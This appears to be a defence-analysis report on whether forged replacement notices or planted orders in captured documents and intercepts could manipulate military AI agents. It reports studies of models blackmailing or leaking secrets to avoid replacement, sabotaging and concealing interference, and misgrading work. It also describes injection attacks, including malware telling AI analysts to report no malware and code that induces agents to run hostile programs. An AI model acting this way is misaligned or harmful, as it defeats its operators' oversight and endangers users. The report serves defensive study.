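Some models did question what they read. In the version without a goal conflict, one model wrote in its reasoning that it could not verify that the new system had the same priorities. It had no better evidence that it would be replaced, yet it acted on that claim. A headquarters would want its agent to question the replacement notice at least as much as the claim about shared priorities.

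### An unverified email from a rival firm

The leaking experiment, set at a fictional military contractor, is the closest of these tests to a forgery. The model had access to sensitive defence blueprints and was instructed to support American industrial competitiveness. A new executive was taking the company in another direction, but the emails included a guarantee that nobody would shut the model down or restrict it. Then someone claiming to represent a rival firm that shared the model's goal asked for the confidential documents in a message.

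All 16 models leaked information at least some of the time, at rates from 4% to 100%. Anthropic noted that the model had no specific evidence that the email was genuine, and concluded that models, like people, are susceptible to scams and phishing. It also warned that taking care not to antagonise a model does not remove the risk, because fraudulent or misread information can still trigger misaligned behaviour.

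The email combined a notice with a request, and the request alone did not cause the leaks. A rival firm has no authority over a contractor's agent, and in the control version, which had no conflict of goals, models refused the same kind of request from an outsider, apart from one leak by Llama 4 Maverick in 100 runs. Models leaked when they also had a reason to think the leak would serve their goal, and part of that reason was the sender's unverified account of who he was. Training an agent to ignore strangers' commands might not prevent such leaks, because the agent would see itself as carrying out its own operator's instructions.

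The researchers also tried forbidding the behaviour. When Claude Opus 4 faced both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, an instruction not to disclose confidential information cut its leak rate from 96% to 75%. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut blackmail from 96% to 37%.

The choice of goal had a larger effect. When the researchers gave Opus 4 eight goals, with no threat to replace it, the leak rate ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for individual autonomy. Operators write the goal, so they have some control over how badly their agent reacts to a false report. Anthropic advised caution before strongly instructing a model to pursue any particular goal.

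### When the agent suspects a fake

A good agent might suspect that a notice of its replacement was false. The nearest evidence comes from a variation of a blackmail experiment in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it called the situation a test 64.8% of the time and real 21.4% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of the runs it called a test.

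The overall blackmail rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs with no verdict. When Opus 4 was not asked whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in at least 86% of runs. Asking seems to have prevented most of the blackmail, largely because the model usually answered that the situation was not real. Anthropic suggested that models may assume a situation is real unless someone raises the question.

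The test can't establish that an agent is about eight times less likely to act on a notice it thinks is forged. The runs were grouped by Opus 4's own judgment of whether they were real, and whatever led it to call some of them real may also have made it more likely to blackmail. Its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its choice. Suspecting a test is also different from suspecting a forgery. In a test, the model's actions have no real consequences and somebody is probably watching. An agent that suspects an enemy wrote the notice still works for a real headquarters, and the useful response is to report the message, but no one has measured how often models do that.

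A model may carry out sabotage even when it suspects that it is being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a scenario in which it could secretly sabotage a project. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't mention this. There were too few runs to tell whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely.

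Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% on the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 7%. That is still far below the rates of 2025, but it means the 0% result depended partly on the model detecting something artificial in the scenario.

If this carries over to military agents, a crude forgery would do little, partly because it resembles a test, but a convincing one would be more dangerous than laboratory rates suggest. Teaching an agent to treat all news of its replacement as fake would not solve the problem, because some of it is real, such as the Pentagon's order to remove Claude.

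### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, meaning that none ever blackmailed anyone in it. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025 (The Next Web, 2026).

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer technical account of the behaviour's likely origin. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with a user, without tools or independent action. In a situation this training had not covered, the model seems to have treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems often do in such stories.

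The first remedy was to train the model on scenarios like the test. Examples in which the model avoided the bad act cut the rate of misalignment only from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also explained its values cut the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. These conversations looked nothing like the test, which gives more reason to hope that the improvement extends to situations nobody has thought to test.

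Kutasov and colleagues state that, of the models Anthropic released, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had any training on scenarios like the test's. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Later models' scores of zero are better evidence of how they would behave, because Anthropic did not train them on such scenarios. Still, Anthropic concedes that its checks cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action on its own.

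In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is relevant to how armed forces set up their agents, because staff who build an agent commonly give it a name of their own choosing. It is unclear whether the name still affects newer models, but this would be simple to check.

Anthropic's zeros also aren't evidence about Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok, the models on the military's GenAI.mil portal. In the summer 2026 study, which covers all three families, Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times each through a simulated AI research project in which managers had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Every model interfered with the project without permission in at least two runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19 and concealed it in 11. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7, Claude Opus 4.8 in 5 and Grok 4.3 in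 3, and all four told the team what they had done. In a different scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the organisation in 3 of 20 runs, and no other model did so more than once.

These rates cannot be used to rank the models. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures, and adjusted this one mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low score for another model may mean only that nobody looked for its weak point. The trigger was also a disputed experiment, not a threat to the agent itself.

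Another experiment in the study comes closer to a forged notice, because the researchers changed only one sentence in the prompt. They asked models to grade records of another AI refusing its operator's instructions. The correct grade was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this grade to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said the opposite grade would have that effect, the error rate fell to 3.3%.

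The sentence only reported what would happen to future models, without telling the model to grade falsely, yet Opus 4.8 changed its answer. Under the first wording, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong grade 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%, but the researchers had chosen refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. The sentence was also in the task instructions, which a model has good reason to trust, and it would probably have less influence in a retrieved document. Even so, the result shows that a model can pass the blackmail test and still let a report about the future of AI models distort its work.

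### Agents that stop, or undo good work

An opponent might not want the agent to respond with blackmail, because the threat would alert the staff. An agent that believed the notice and quietly stopped working would be more useful to the opponent.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested whether agents working on programming tasks would obey a forged order to stop. The order was hidden in files and database results that the agent had to read, and it claimed that a human overseer had asked for an emergency halt. Each model received 32 such messages, and any stop counted as a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12. Claude Fable 5 stopped once, and the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B never did.

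The message was part notice and part order, so it is unclear which part worked. Another of their results suggests that a notice alone may be enough. In their main tests, which used genuine requests, one of the six messages gave no command and only reported that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the results. In all three sets of tasks, models kept working less often after this message than after any of the other five. These models, however, had instructions on how to stop and a way to check the sender, which an agent reading a forged notice might lack.

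Models that resisted the planted message also failed to comply with some genuine stop requests. When the researchers sent genuine requests as plain text that the models could not verify, Fable 5 failed to comply in 23.0% of cases on one set of tasks, Qwen in 47.5% and Gemini in 4.0%. Once Fable 5 could check a signature, its failure rate on genuine requests fell to zero. Without such a check, an agent that resists false shutdown messages may also ignore genuine ones.

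News of replacement can also make a model more willing to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. A team at Google DeepMind then tried a stronger shutdown request on three leading models, adding that the operators would wipe them and install a more capable system, and the models no longer resisted.

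In Anthropic's scenario, nearly the same news had led to blackmail. The DeepMind models were given a clear request and a reason for it, and they had no secret to exploit. An operator would welcome their response to a genuine notice, but the same response to a forged one would let the opponent disable the agent.

A false report can also lead an agent to damage work that is already correct. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent finished a job or inherited a finished one, and then received a false claim that the work had caused a fault. The agent could not access the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Of the 14 models tested, the worst-performing model damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding records that supported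 the work.

An agent at a headquarters would often be in that position, because it can't check a report by observing events directly. The accusations in this experiment came with a request to resolve the problem, so they were not pure notices. But the request didn't specify a remedy, and the agents chose the damaging step themselves. Mao and colleagues found that accusations were especially risky when they were backed by someone's authority or written into the project's background files.

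### Are the tests too artificial?

Anthropic acknowledged most of the objections to its 2025 study in the original report. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave. They removed the honest alternatives, for instance by implying that employees had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. They also placed the affair and the shutdown plan close together, which may have led models to use every detail, as a character in a story would. An agent doing real work usually has other options, and Anthropic found that models preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when they had any.

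The researchers replied that the tests show what models are capable of, and that more realistic tests might produce more misbehavior, since Opus 4 misbehaved more when its output described the situation as real. Most of the other models also blackmailed at high rates, although nobody had tuned the prompts to elicit blackmail from them.

A run of coincidences that is very unlikely to happen by accident is less unlikely if an enemy arranges it. The researchers built their scenario out of emails, and an enemy who controlled a mailbox could write emails too. But the enemy would need several forged emails that agreed with one another and with the genuine mail around them. The agent would also need the means to do harm, and a person at the headquarters could give it an honest alternative again just by being available to answer a question.

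In 2025, Anthropic knew of no case of agentic misalignment outside a test, but an arguable case is now known. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer who maintains open-source software rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The incident involved no forgery or threat of replacement, so it shows only that an agent can attempt coercion outside a laboratory.

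Thorstad argues that the evidence on shutdown resistance is too weak to support fears of a global catastrophe. The experiment by Schlatter and colleagues was one study of one harmless task, and once models had clearer instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. Thorstad does not expect critics to dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. That is enough for an opponent who needs only one agent in one headquarters to react badly, not a global catastrophe. Even then, resistance in a model's output has an effect only if the surrounding program carries it out, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, so the agent's permissions limit the damage.

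*Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for taking the tests seriously in military settings. It accepts that critics have reasonably called the scenarios unrealistic, and that researchers have seen worse behaviour in experiments than in deployed systems. But it argues that a failure in a contrived scenario still counts, and limits how much assurance a developer can give about any other scenario. Conflict also tends to produce situations unlike those in training, through friction, deception and rapid change, and hidden misalignment is more likely to surface in them. An enemy would try to create such situations on purpose.

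CNAS argues this without measurements from military systems, and unfamiliar situations might just as well make an agent hesitate or ask for help. But the argument fits well with the explanation that Kutasov and colleagues gave two months later, which traced the blackmail to a situation that safety training had not covered. CNAS also worried that stories about military AI turning on its operators might influence models deployed in defence. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misalignment. In one experiment, training on such stories and on documents about the principles Claude should follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. If fiction is part of the cause, developers can reduce its effect, but they would need to do so for every model that a military uses.

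### A notice from inside or outside

In the 2025 tests, the news that the model would be replaced came through the company's own email, from named colleagues with the power to carry it out, so the model had good reason to believe it. A forger who had broken into a headquarters' email could imitate this closely, so the published rates are most relevant to this kind of forger.

They are much weaker evidence about the notebook in the bridge report, where the notice is enemy gossip. A sensible agent would ask how an enemy soldier could know. No published experiment has varied the source of a replacement notice to see whether models take the source into account, and an agent could not do so if the page no longer showed where it came from.

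## Can captured documents and devices carry a forged message?

The notebook page in the bridge report bypassed every network barrier because the brigade's own side carried it in, as is normal with captured material. An opponent who plants a notebook or phone controls everything in it. A forged order should still fail, since a headquarters has no reason to let its agent take direction from enemy papers. False facts are more dangerous, and armies were deceived by planted papers long before they had AI agents. A claim that the agent is being replaced is a special case because the staff could check it in a minute, if anyone thought to ask them.

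### From the patrol to the database

The American name for this work is document and media exploitation. *DoD Document and Media Exploitation (DOMEX)* (2011), a Department of Defense policy directive, applies the term to processing, translating, analysing and distributing papers and electronic media that the government holds and the public cannot obtain.

The operating procedures of the Combined Media Processing Center-Qatar (2005) give a detailed public account of the steps for handling Iraqi files captured during the Iraq war. By September 2005 the center had about 1,000 people and had processed more than 114 million pages.

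Units in Iraq boxed what they seized and shipped it to a warehouse, where staff separated paper from disks and tapes. Technicians made a bit-by-bit copy of each disk on an isolated network, which they called the Dirty LAN, and stored the original. They searched the copy for 1,806 English and Arabic keywords and used filters to extract text, email and pictures. During triage, linguists looked at every paper and extracted file and ranked each by intelligence value. They set aside ordinary newspapers and magazines as having none.

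Clerks scanned the papers that passed triage. Software converted the digital files to PDF and removed any macros and viruses, and staff carried the results on a CD to the translators' network. A translator there wrote an English summary of each item and indexed the people, organisations and equipment in it. After a review, the record went into a national database that analysts across the intelligence agencies could search. Analysts who did not request a full translation would have had only the summary in English.

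### Text that nobody notices

An attacker can hide instructions in a PDF by making the text white or very small, as Air Force Times reported in November 2025. A person sees a blank margin, but a model may receive the hidden words, depending on how the file reaches it.

| Step | What happens to text a reader would miss |
|---|---|
| Copying a disk bit by bit | It survives, along with comments, file properties and some deleted files |
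| Scanning paper | Only visible marks survive, though these can include print too small for a hurried reader |
| Converting a file to PDF | Macros and viruses go, but white or tiny text can remain |
| Extracting the text | Hidden words come out with the rest, without the colour or size that hid them |
| Machine translation | The words come out in English and look like the rest of the page |
| A linguist's summary | The text disappears unless the linguist noticed it and thought it mattered |
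| A model's summary | The model may drop the text, repeat it or act on it |

The virus removal in Qatar protected computers from malicious programs but did not guard against forged text, which at that time could mislead only people. A modern system could convert every digital page to an image and pass on only the words that software can read from it. That would remove white text on a white background, but not a visible forged line on a page that nobody has time to read.

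A model may be the only reader of most captured pages, so a forger has little need to hide a message from people by using white text. The Washington Times (2023) reported that by late December 2023 Israeli analysts had 65 million computer files and half a million documents from Hamas to work through. The Israeli captured documents unit had 350 people, according to Bob in *IDF's Captured Documents Unit Saves Soldiers' Lives*. At one minute per file and eight hours a day, they would have needed more than a year to read all the files.

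Language models have begun to take over the linguists' work. Riverside Research's *Augmenting Foreign Materiel Exploitation*, a contractor's account of its own product, describes a prototype called Forest, built for a US Air Force squadron that studies foreign equipment. Forest translates, summarises and tags files from recovered devices "without user involvement". In Qatar a linguist looked at each file before it left the isolated network. With Forest, a model can process the files before anyone looks at them, and its tags may determine which ones a person opens. DefenseScoop reports that US Special Operations Command has also asked industry for an AI tool to sort and analyse exploited material, including captured documents and phones.

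### The letter in the briefcase

Captured papers are credible because their owners never expected to lose them. Colonel Joseph Cox made this point about terrorists and criminals in an Army article quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Document Exploitation as a New Intelligence Discipline*. Someone who plants a paper exploits the assumption that its owner lost it unintentionally.

In April 1943, British intelligence used forged documents in Operation Mincemeat to make Germany expect Allied landings in Greece and Sardinia rather than Sicily, the real target. Two officers, Ewen Montagu and Charles Cholmondeley, dressed the body of a homeless man as a Royal Marines major, and a submarine released it off the Spanish port of Huelva with a briefcase attached. The most important paper inside was a private letter between two British generals about forces for a landing in Greece, with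 Sicily described as a cover target.

The planners put great care into everything around the letter. The dead man carried ticket stubs, love letters, a photograph of a fiancée and a note from his bank about an overdraft. The general who signed the main letter had written it himself. Montagu and Cholmondeley chose Huelva because a German agent there had good contacts among Spanish officials. After the body came ashore, the British sent worried signals about the missing briefcase, expecting the Germans to read them.

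Spain eventually returned the briefcase. Examiners in London could tell from the paper that someone had taken the letters out of their sealed envelopes, which showed that someone had read the forgery but not that anyone believed it. Evidence that the Germans believed it came in mid-May, about two weeks after the submarine released the body, when codebreakers deciphered a German message warning of landings in Greece. Germany sent reinforcements there, including an armoured division from France, and the Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because Hitler already feared an attack in the Balkans and a wider British deception was promoting the same story.

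The letter worked the way a forged notice does. It gave German staff officers a premise they were ready to accept, and they drew the conclusion themselves, although the letter contained no order to any German.

The ticket stubs and the overdraft were there for people who would search the dead man's pockets. An AI agent that receives only one extracted letter would not see them, so the forger would have less to invent and fewer details to get wrong. But he would find it much harder to learn whether he had succeeded, because nobody would return a planted laptop. Unless he could read the headquarters' traffic, he would have to infer the agent's reaction from what the brigade did next.

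### Text written for machine analysts

Malware analysis is the closest civilian equivalent of this work. Analysts take a file apart because it is hostile. Many now use a language model to help, and malware authors know that they do.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample uploaded anonymously in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspect files. The code contained a passage telling any AI model that read it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. The program looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment.

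In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment, hidden in white or tiny text. One co-author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who let a chatbot do their work. The discovery shows that people with no background in hacking will hide instructions in a document when they suspect that a machine will read it, but it doesn't show that the instructions improved any reviews.

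A year later, one malware author was using false reports. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that steals data from Apple computers. The company links the program with high confidence to a hacking group aligned with North Korea. It contains 38 fake system messages, formatted to look as if they came from the software that runs the analyst's model. The messages report expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. SentinelLABS thinks they are meant to make the model abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis.

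This is the closest known case of a forged notice in real use. A false report that a session is failing resembles a false report that someone will switch the system off tonight, and the apparent author is the kind of opponent a military agent would face. SentinelLABS did not report testing the messages on a model, so it is unknown whether they work. In experiments by Biyani and colleagues, though, several current models stopped work after reading a planted message about an emergency halt.

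### "Friendly Fire"

Khlaaf and Milanov of the AI Now Institute published an attack called "Friendly Fire" on 8 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The attack targets programming agents that have been asked to inspect untrusted code for security problems. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* explains that the researchers added a disguised malicious program and some supporting files to a copy of a genuine software library. The added text presented running the program as a routine part of the check the user had requested, without bluntly commanding it, and the agent ran the program on the user's own machine.

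Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in modes where software, rather than a person, approves most of the agent's commands. In some runs Opus 4.8 detected that the malicious program did not match the source code supplied with it, but ran the program anyway. The researchers report repeated success but give no rate, so the result can't be compared with the percentages from the injection contests.

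The task is very similar to examining a captured laptop. In both cases the user gives the agent suspect material and asks what is in it, and the accompanying notes influence how the agent examines it. The result also helps explain why Check Point's sample failed. Its author told the model to abandon its task, whereas Khlaaf and Milanov offered the agent what looked like a good way to do its task.

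The AI Now Institute concludes that AI agents are not fit for national security work. It advises against letting any agent take in untrusted data if the agent can run code or if its output will inform decisions critical to security. Captured material is collected to inform such decisions, so the advice would rule out using agents to analyze it.

That goes further than the experiment supports. "Friendly Fire" needed an agent that could run programs, which a model that can only return a summary can't do. Such a model can still write a misleading summary, but without the model most of those 65 million files would wait months for a reader. The evidence more directly supports a narrower rule, that an agent examining captured devices should never be able to run what it finds. Riverside Research says Forest only translates, summarises and tags. But the same squadron has commissioned a second system,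 Pandora, which links the tools the squadron's engineers use to take foreign equipment apart and prepares those tools for use with language models, so whoever adds the models will have to decide what they may run.

### An order from the wrong side

A military agent can follow a rule against obeying anything in captured material without missing a valid order, because captured pages have no authority over it. Even a perfect copy of a genuine brigade order, found in an enemy truck, is only evidence that the enemy had a copy. The rule that suits a civilian office assistant therefore also suits a military agent here, provided the agent knows which pages are captured.

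Models break such rules occasionally, and a planted device can give the forger more tries in a single capture than a planted notebook does. Suppose he put a different version of his order in each of 1,000 files, and each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, which is the single-attempt rate for the most resistant model. The probability that at least one would succeed is $1-0.998^{1000}$, or about 86%. The true figure is probably lower because real tries are not independent, and the staff would also have more chances to notice an odd sentence.

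For this reason, the instruction to the model should not be the only safeguard. In the Defense News article that Air Force Times carried, Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyber unit, said that organisations cannot fully prevent injection and have to limit its effects. Limiting the effects is fairly easy for captured files, because the model that reads them does not need tools for sending messages, changing a watch list or tasking a drone. Without those tools, a model that follows a forged order can spoil a summary but do little else.

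Keeping the page marked as captured is harder. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out their common format for encoding such material in *Document and Media Exploitation*. A database can therefore record that a page came from the enemy, but whoever builds the agent decides whether to give the model that record. In the bridge example, the second agent retrieved a summary that listed the brigade's own system as its author, so a rule against obeying captured pages would not have applied to the summary.

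### A notice the staff could check

A rule of this kind can't stop false information, because the agent reads the page to get information. A planted map that marks a minefield where there are no mines, or a letter that gives the wrong crossing for a bridging unit, can deceive an agent as the letter in the briefcase deceived German officers. Other sources may contradict the false claim, and an agent might check the map against drone pictures faster than a tired analyst would. But it might also repeat the claim in a dozen summaries before anyone looks at the original.

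News that the agent will be replaced is less believable in an enemy's notebook than in a headquarters email. It is also much easier to check than a planted map, because a brigade can ask its own staff whether they plan to change the software, while the Germans had no way to ask London whether Greece was really the target. However, models in the published tests usually acted on such news without checking it with anyone. An agent also can't check the news if it has no way to contact the staff or if no one is awake to answer.

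Timing makes this notice harder still to deliver. The forger has to hope that a patrol finds the notebook, that someone sends it back, and that the page gets through triage and translation before the shutdown date written on it. Defenders can't rely on this delay, however. The Department of Defense directive calls for results to be available to military operations "as rapidly as feasible", and Bob reports that leaders of the Israeli unit sometimes contacted officers in the field directly with findings. Language models will shorten the delay further. For now, a forger has little reason to use a notebook to make an agent react to its own replacement, but good reason to use one to mislead a brigade about a river crossing if the forger can wait.

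## Can intercepted communications carry a forged message?

Someone who knows an enemy is recording his calls can put words into that enemy's intelligence system just by talking, without stealing a password or leaving anything for a patrol to find. Israel and Ukraine both use AI to process intercepted speech, so the route exists. No public report describes anyone using it to plant an order or a false notice for an AI agent.

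The opponent has little control over what happens after he speaks. A person or a program has to pick his call out of thousands, and software may change his wording before an agent reads it. A plain false statement should survive those changes better than a carefully worded instruction.

### From a radio call to a model's context

Primer's *A New Era of Warfare* (2022) describes the steps in unusual detail. Primer, an American company that sells AI software for defence and intelligence work, tested its tools on Russian commanders' unencrypted radio transmissions early in the invasion of Ukraine, using audio from receivers that stream over the internet. Primer ran the test itself, and WNYC's *The Role of AI in the Russia-Ukraine War*, an interview with a reporter who covered the test, leaves open whether Ukrainian troops had intercepted the same traffic.

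Software first reduced the static and discarded recordings of music or of people who weren't speaking Russian. One model then transcribed the Russian and another translated it into English, and human experts could review the result. Other models labelled the topics, identified names, places and weapons, and condensed hours of talk into a few lines. Today a single large model could do several of these steps, but the speaker's words would still go through much the same process.

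| Step | What survives of a spoken message | What survives of an email or text message |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Every word, as sound, if the signal is clear | Every word, including any hidden text |
| Selection | Every word, but most calls go no further | Every word, but most messages go no further |
| Transcription | The words without the voice or tone, and with some of them misheard | No change, because the message is already text |
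| Translation | Most of the meaning, in different words | Most of the meaning, in different words |
| Summary | Only what the person or model writing it picked out | Only what the person or model writing it picked out |

Automated processing can lose even the meaning of an intercepted message. Primer's weapons model did not recognise "Helis" as helicopters, and its place-name model missed the map coordinates that artillery units read out. Code words are harder still. The Los Angeles Times' *Detecting Russian 'carrots' and 'tea bags'* (2024) describes a Ukrainian listener who heard a Russian order to brew five Chinese tea bags on "38 orange". He knew that this meant firing five Chinese-made shells at a particular Ukrainian position, which a literal translation would not have conveyed. He warned the commander there of the attack without using any of the order's original words.

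A forger using speech cannot rely on tricks that depend on how text looks, such as the formatting of the fake system messages that SentinelLABS found in malware. An opponent can speak a sentence addressed to a machine, but it will arrive as one more line of translated conversation. No one knows how much less effective this makes it, because the injection contests described earlier used written text. A false fact should lose much less of its effect, since a report that the bridge is down means the same thing in either language.

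One of Primer's models could help a forger. It finds orders in the radio traffic and timestamps them, so that analysts can subscribe to a live feed and learn of, for example, an order to retreat. But the feed consists entirely of commands, with most of the surrounding conversation removed. An agent reading it would have to keep in mind that every command came from the enemy and was meant for someone else.

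### Unit 8200's language model

The largest known project of this kind is Israeli. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with Local Call and the Guardian, describes a large language model that the army's Unit 8200 was training on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations. Officers would be able to ask it about particular people.

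Some of this account comes from named sources. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, told a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv that the team had tried to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever held. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty.

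The rest of the account relies on unnamed sources. Three security sources confirmed that the model existed, and one put its training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. Unit 8200 was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started using it. The army's spokesperson did not answer their specific questions.

The unit's smaller models matter more here because, according to +972 Magazine, they were already in use. They transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew, classify it and make it searchable. Intelligence sources said that commanders who know no Arabic can now read translated intercepts without going through the unit's language centres. That saves time, but it removes a linguist who might have noticed that a caller sounded as if he was reading from a script, which neither a commander nor an agent could tell from the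 Hebrew text.

One source described a model that scans the material for words suggesting "troublemaking". This makes selection less random, because a caller who wants attention can talk about whatever he thinks the listeners are looking for. He could also falsely implicate someone else, such as a neighbour. Several sources told the reporters that a vague suspicion is often enough to detain a Palestinian without trial, so a false call might harm the person named rather than the army.

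Intercepts used as training data can influence what a model learns, but they do not appear in its context when it answers a question. A caller trying to plant a forged message this way would have to guess what effect a few sentences might have among 100 billion words.

### Russian radio traffic in Ukraine

Ukraine's best-documented system is Griselda. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian audio from several sources, identifies people and places, and links them across conversations. It applies similar methods to the group chats in which Ukrainian soldiers report what they have seen.

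There is good evidence that Ukrainian forces work with the developers. Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence* reported an announcement by a government minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, that the team was cooperating with several military and security units. The system's performance is less certain. Its founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, estimates that it cuts human labour by 99%, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* notes that nobody has independently verified the figure. People still do some of this work. An undated job notice on a Ukrainian Ministry of Defence recruiting site asks for someone who understands spoken Russian fluently to transcribe audio files for a brigade.

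Griselda's findings go onto the digital map of Delta, the Ukrainian forces' shared picture of the battlefield. Drone operators near a reported position can then fly over and look. Each false report uses up a flight, but this is a strong check on a false report of trucks at a crossing, though not on a false statement about what the enemy intends to do next week.

Phalanx, an AI assistant still in development, would use intercepted communications to help advise on operations. Oleksandr Nastenko, who commands Ukraine's 475th assault regiment, described it to BBC Ukraine, according to Delo.ua's *Штучний інтелект допомагатиме ЗСУ планувати бойові операції*. It would combine voice intercepts with drone video, written reports and weather data. At first it would do the job of a battle captain, the officer who follows a fight as it develops and helps to coordinate it. Later it would draw on records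 of successful operations to recommend what to do. A false intercept could then affect a recommendation within minutes.

The US military's Maven system takes in signals intelligence, but it is unclear from public descriptions whether its language-model tools read transcripts of intercepted speech.

### Scharre's warning

In April 2026, Paul Scharre, a military AI specialist at CNAS, warned in Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* that malicious text in an email or in intercepted enemy communications could make a model drop its earlier instructions and follow an attacker's. This is an expert's judgement, and he did not describe an actual case or a test on intercepts.

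The injection contests support his warning about email, and an intercepted email could carry the same planted text into a model's context. The warning is weaker for speech, which loses its exact wording before it reaches the model. A headquarters can also extend its rule for captured papers to intercepts, so that its agent never takes direction from either. An opponent could get around that rule by impersonating a commander on the brigade's own radio net, but that would not rely on interception.

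A month earlier, Scharre had noted more broadly in a CNAS commentary (2026) that an enemy can undermine an AI system it has no access to by placing false data in the system's surroundings. A spoken lie meant for eavesdroppers fits that description, and armies have long told such lies.

### Talking for the enemy's listeners

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies wanted Germany to expect attacks on Norway and the Pas-de-Calais instead. They invented armies in Scotland and south-east England, and signals units imitated the radio traffic those armies would have produced. The number of transmitters, their locations and the pattern of calls between them would suggest a headquarters with divisions under it, even to German listeners who could not understand the messages.

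Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings, but double agents had been telling it the same story. Roger Hesketh, who helped run the deception and later wrote its history, found no evidence that the false radio traffic in Scotland had contributed anything. The Germans may not have been listening to it.

Two years earlier, the US Navy had used a single false message and learned almost at once that it had worked. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese signals stood for Midway, an island base in the Pacific, so they had the garrison report by radio, in plain language, that its fresh-water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they deciphered a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. The Japanese listeners had believed the false report and passed it on, which the Americans knew only because they could read Japanese signals.

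Analysts check intercepts against other evidence. In *War in Ukraine*, from the London defence institute RUSI, an analyst described asking whether a transmission fits what is visible on the ground and what other sources report. If Russian soldiers are seen carrying unencrypted radios and analysts then intercept unencrypted transmissions, each observation supports the other. The radio traffic is then probably real, but the speaker may still be lying.

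The equipment that records a call can help with that by logging the time, the frequency and sometimes the direction of the signal, which the speaker can't alter just by choosing his words. If he claims to be at the river crossing but the signal comes from 40 km away, something is wrong. An agent could make this comparison quickly if it receives those details with the transcript. In the bridge report, the sergeant copied a single line from the conversation and left out everything else.

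### Getting heard, and finding out

A forged message can easily reach the enemy's interceptors. A Ukrainian radio operator quoted in Baltic Sentinel's *Ukrainian radio intelligence a crucial edge in the battle against Russian artillery* said that both sides intercept each other's communications, so a Russian speaker on an open frequency can assume that the enemy is listening. But he has to use a channel that the enemy can understand, and a sudden discussion of important plans on an open frequency may look staged.

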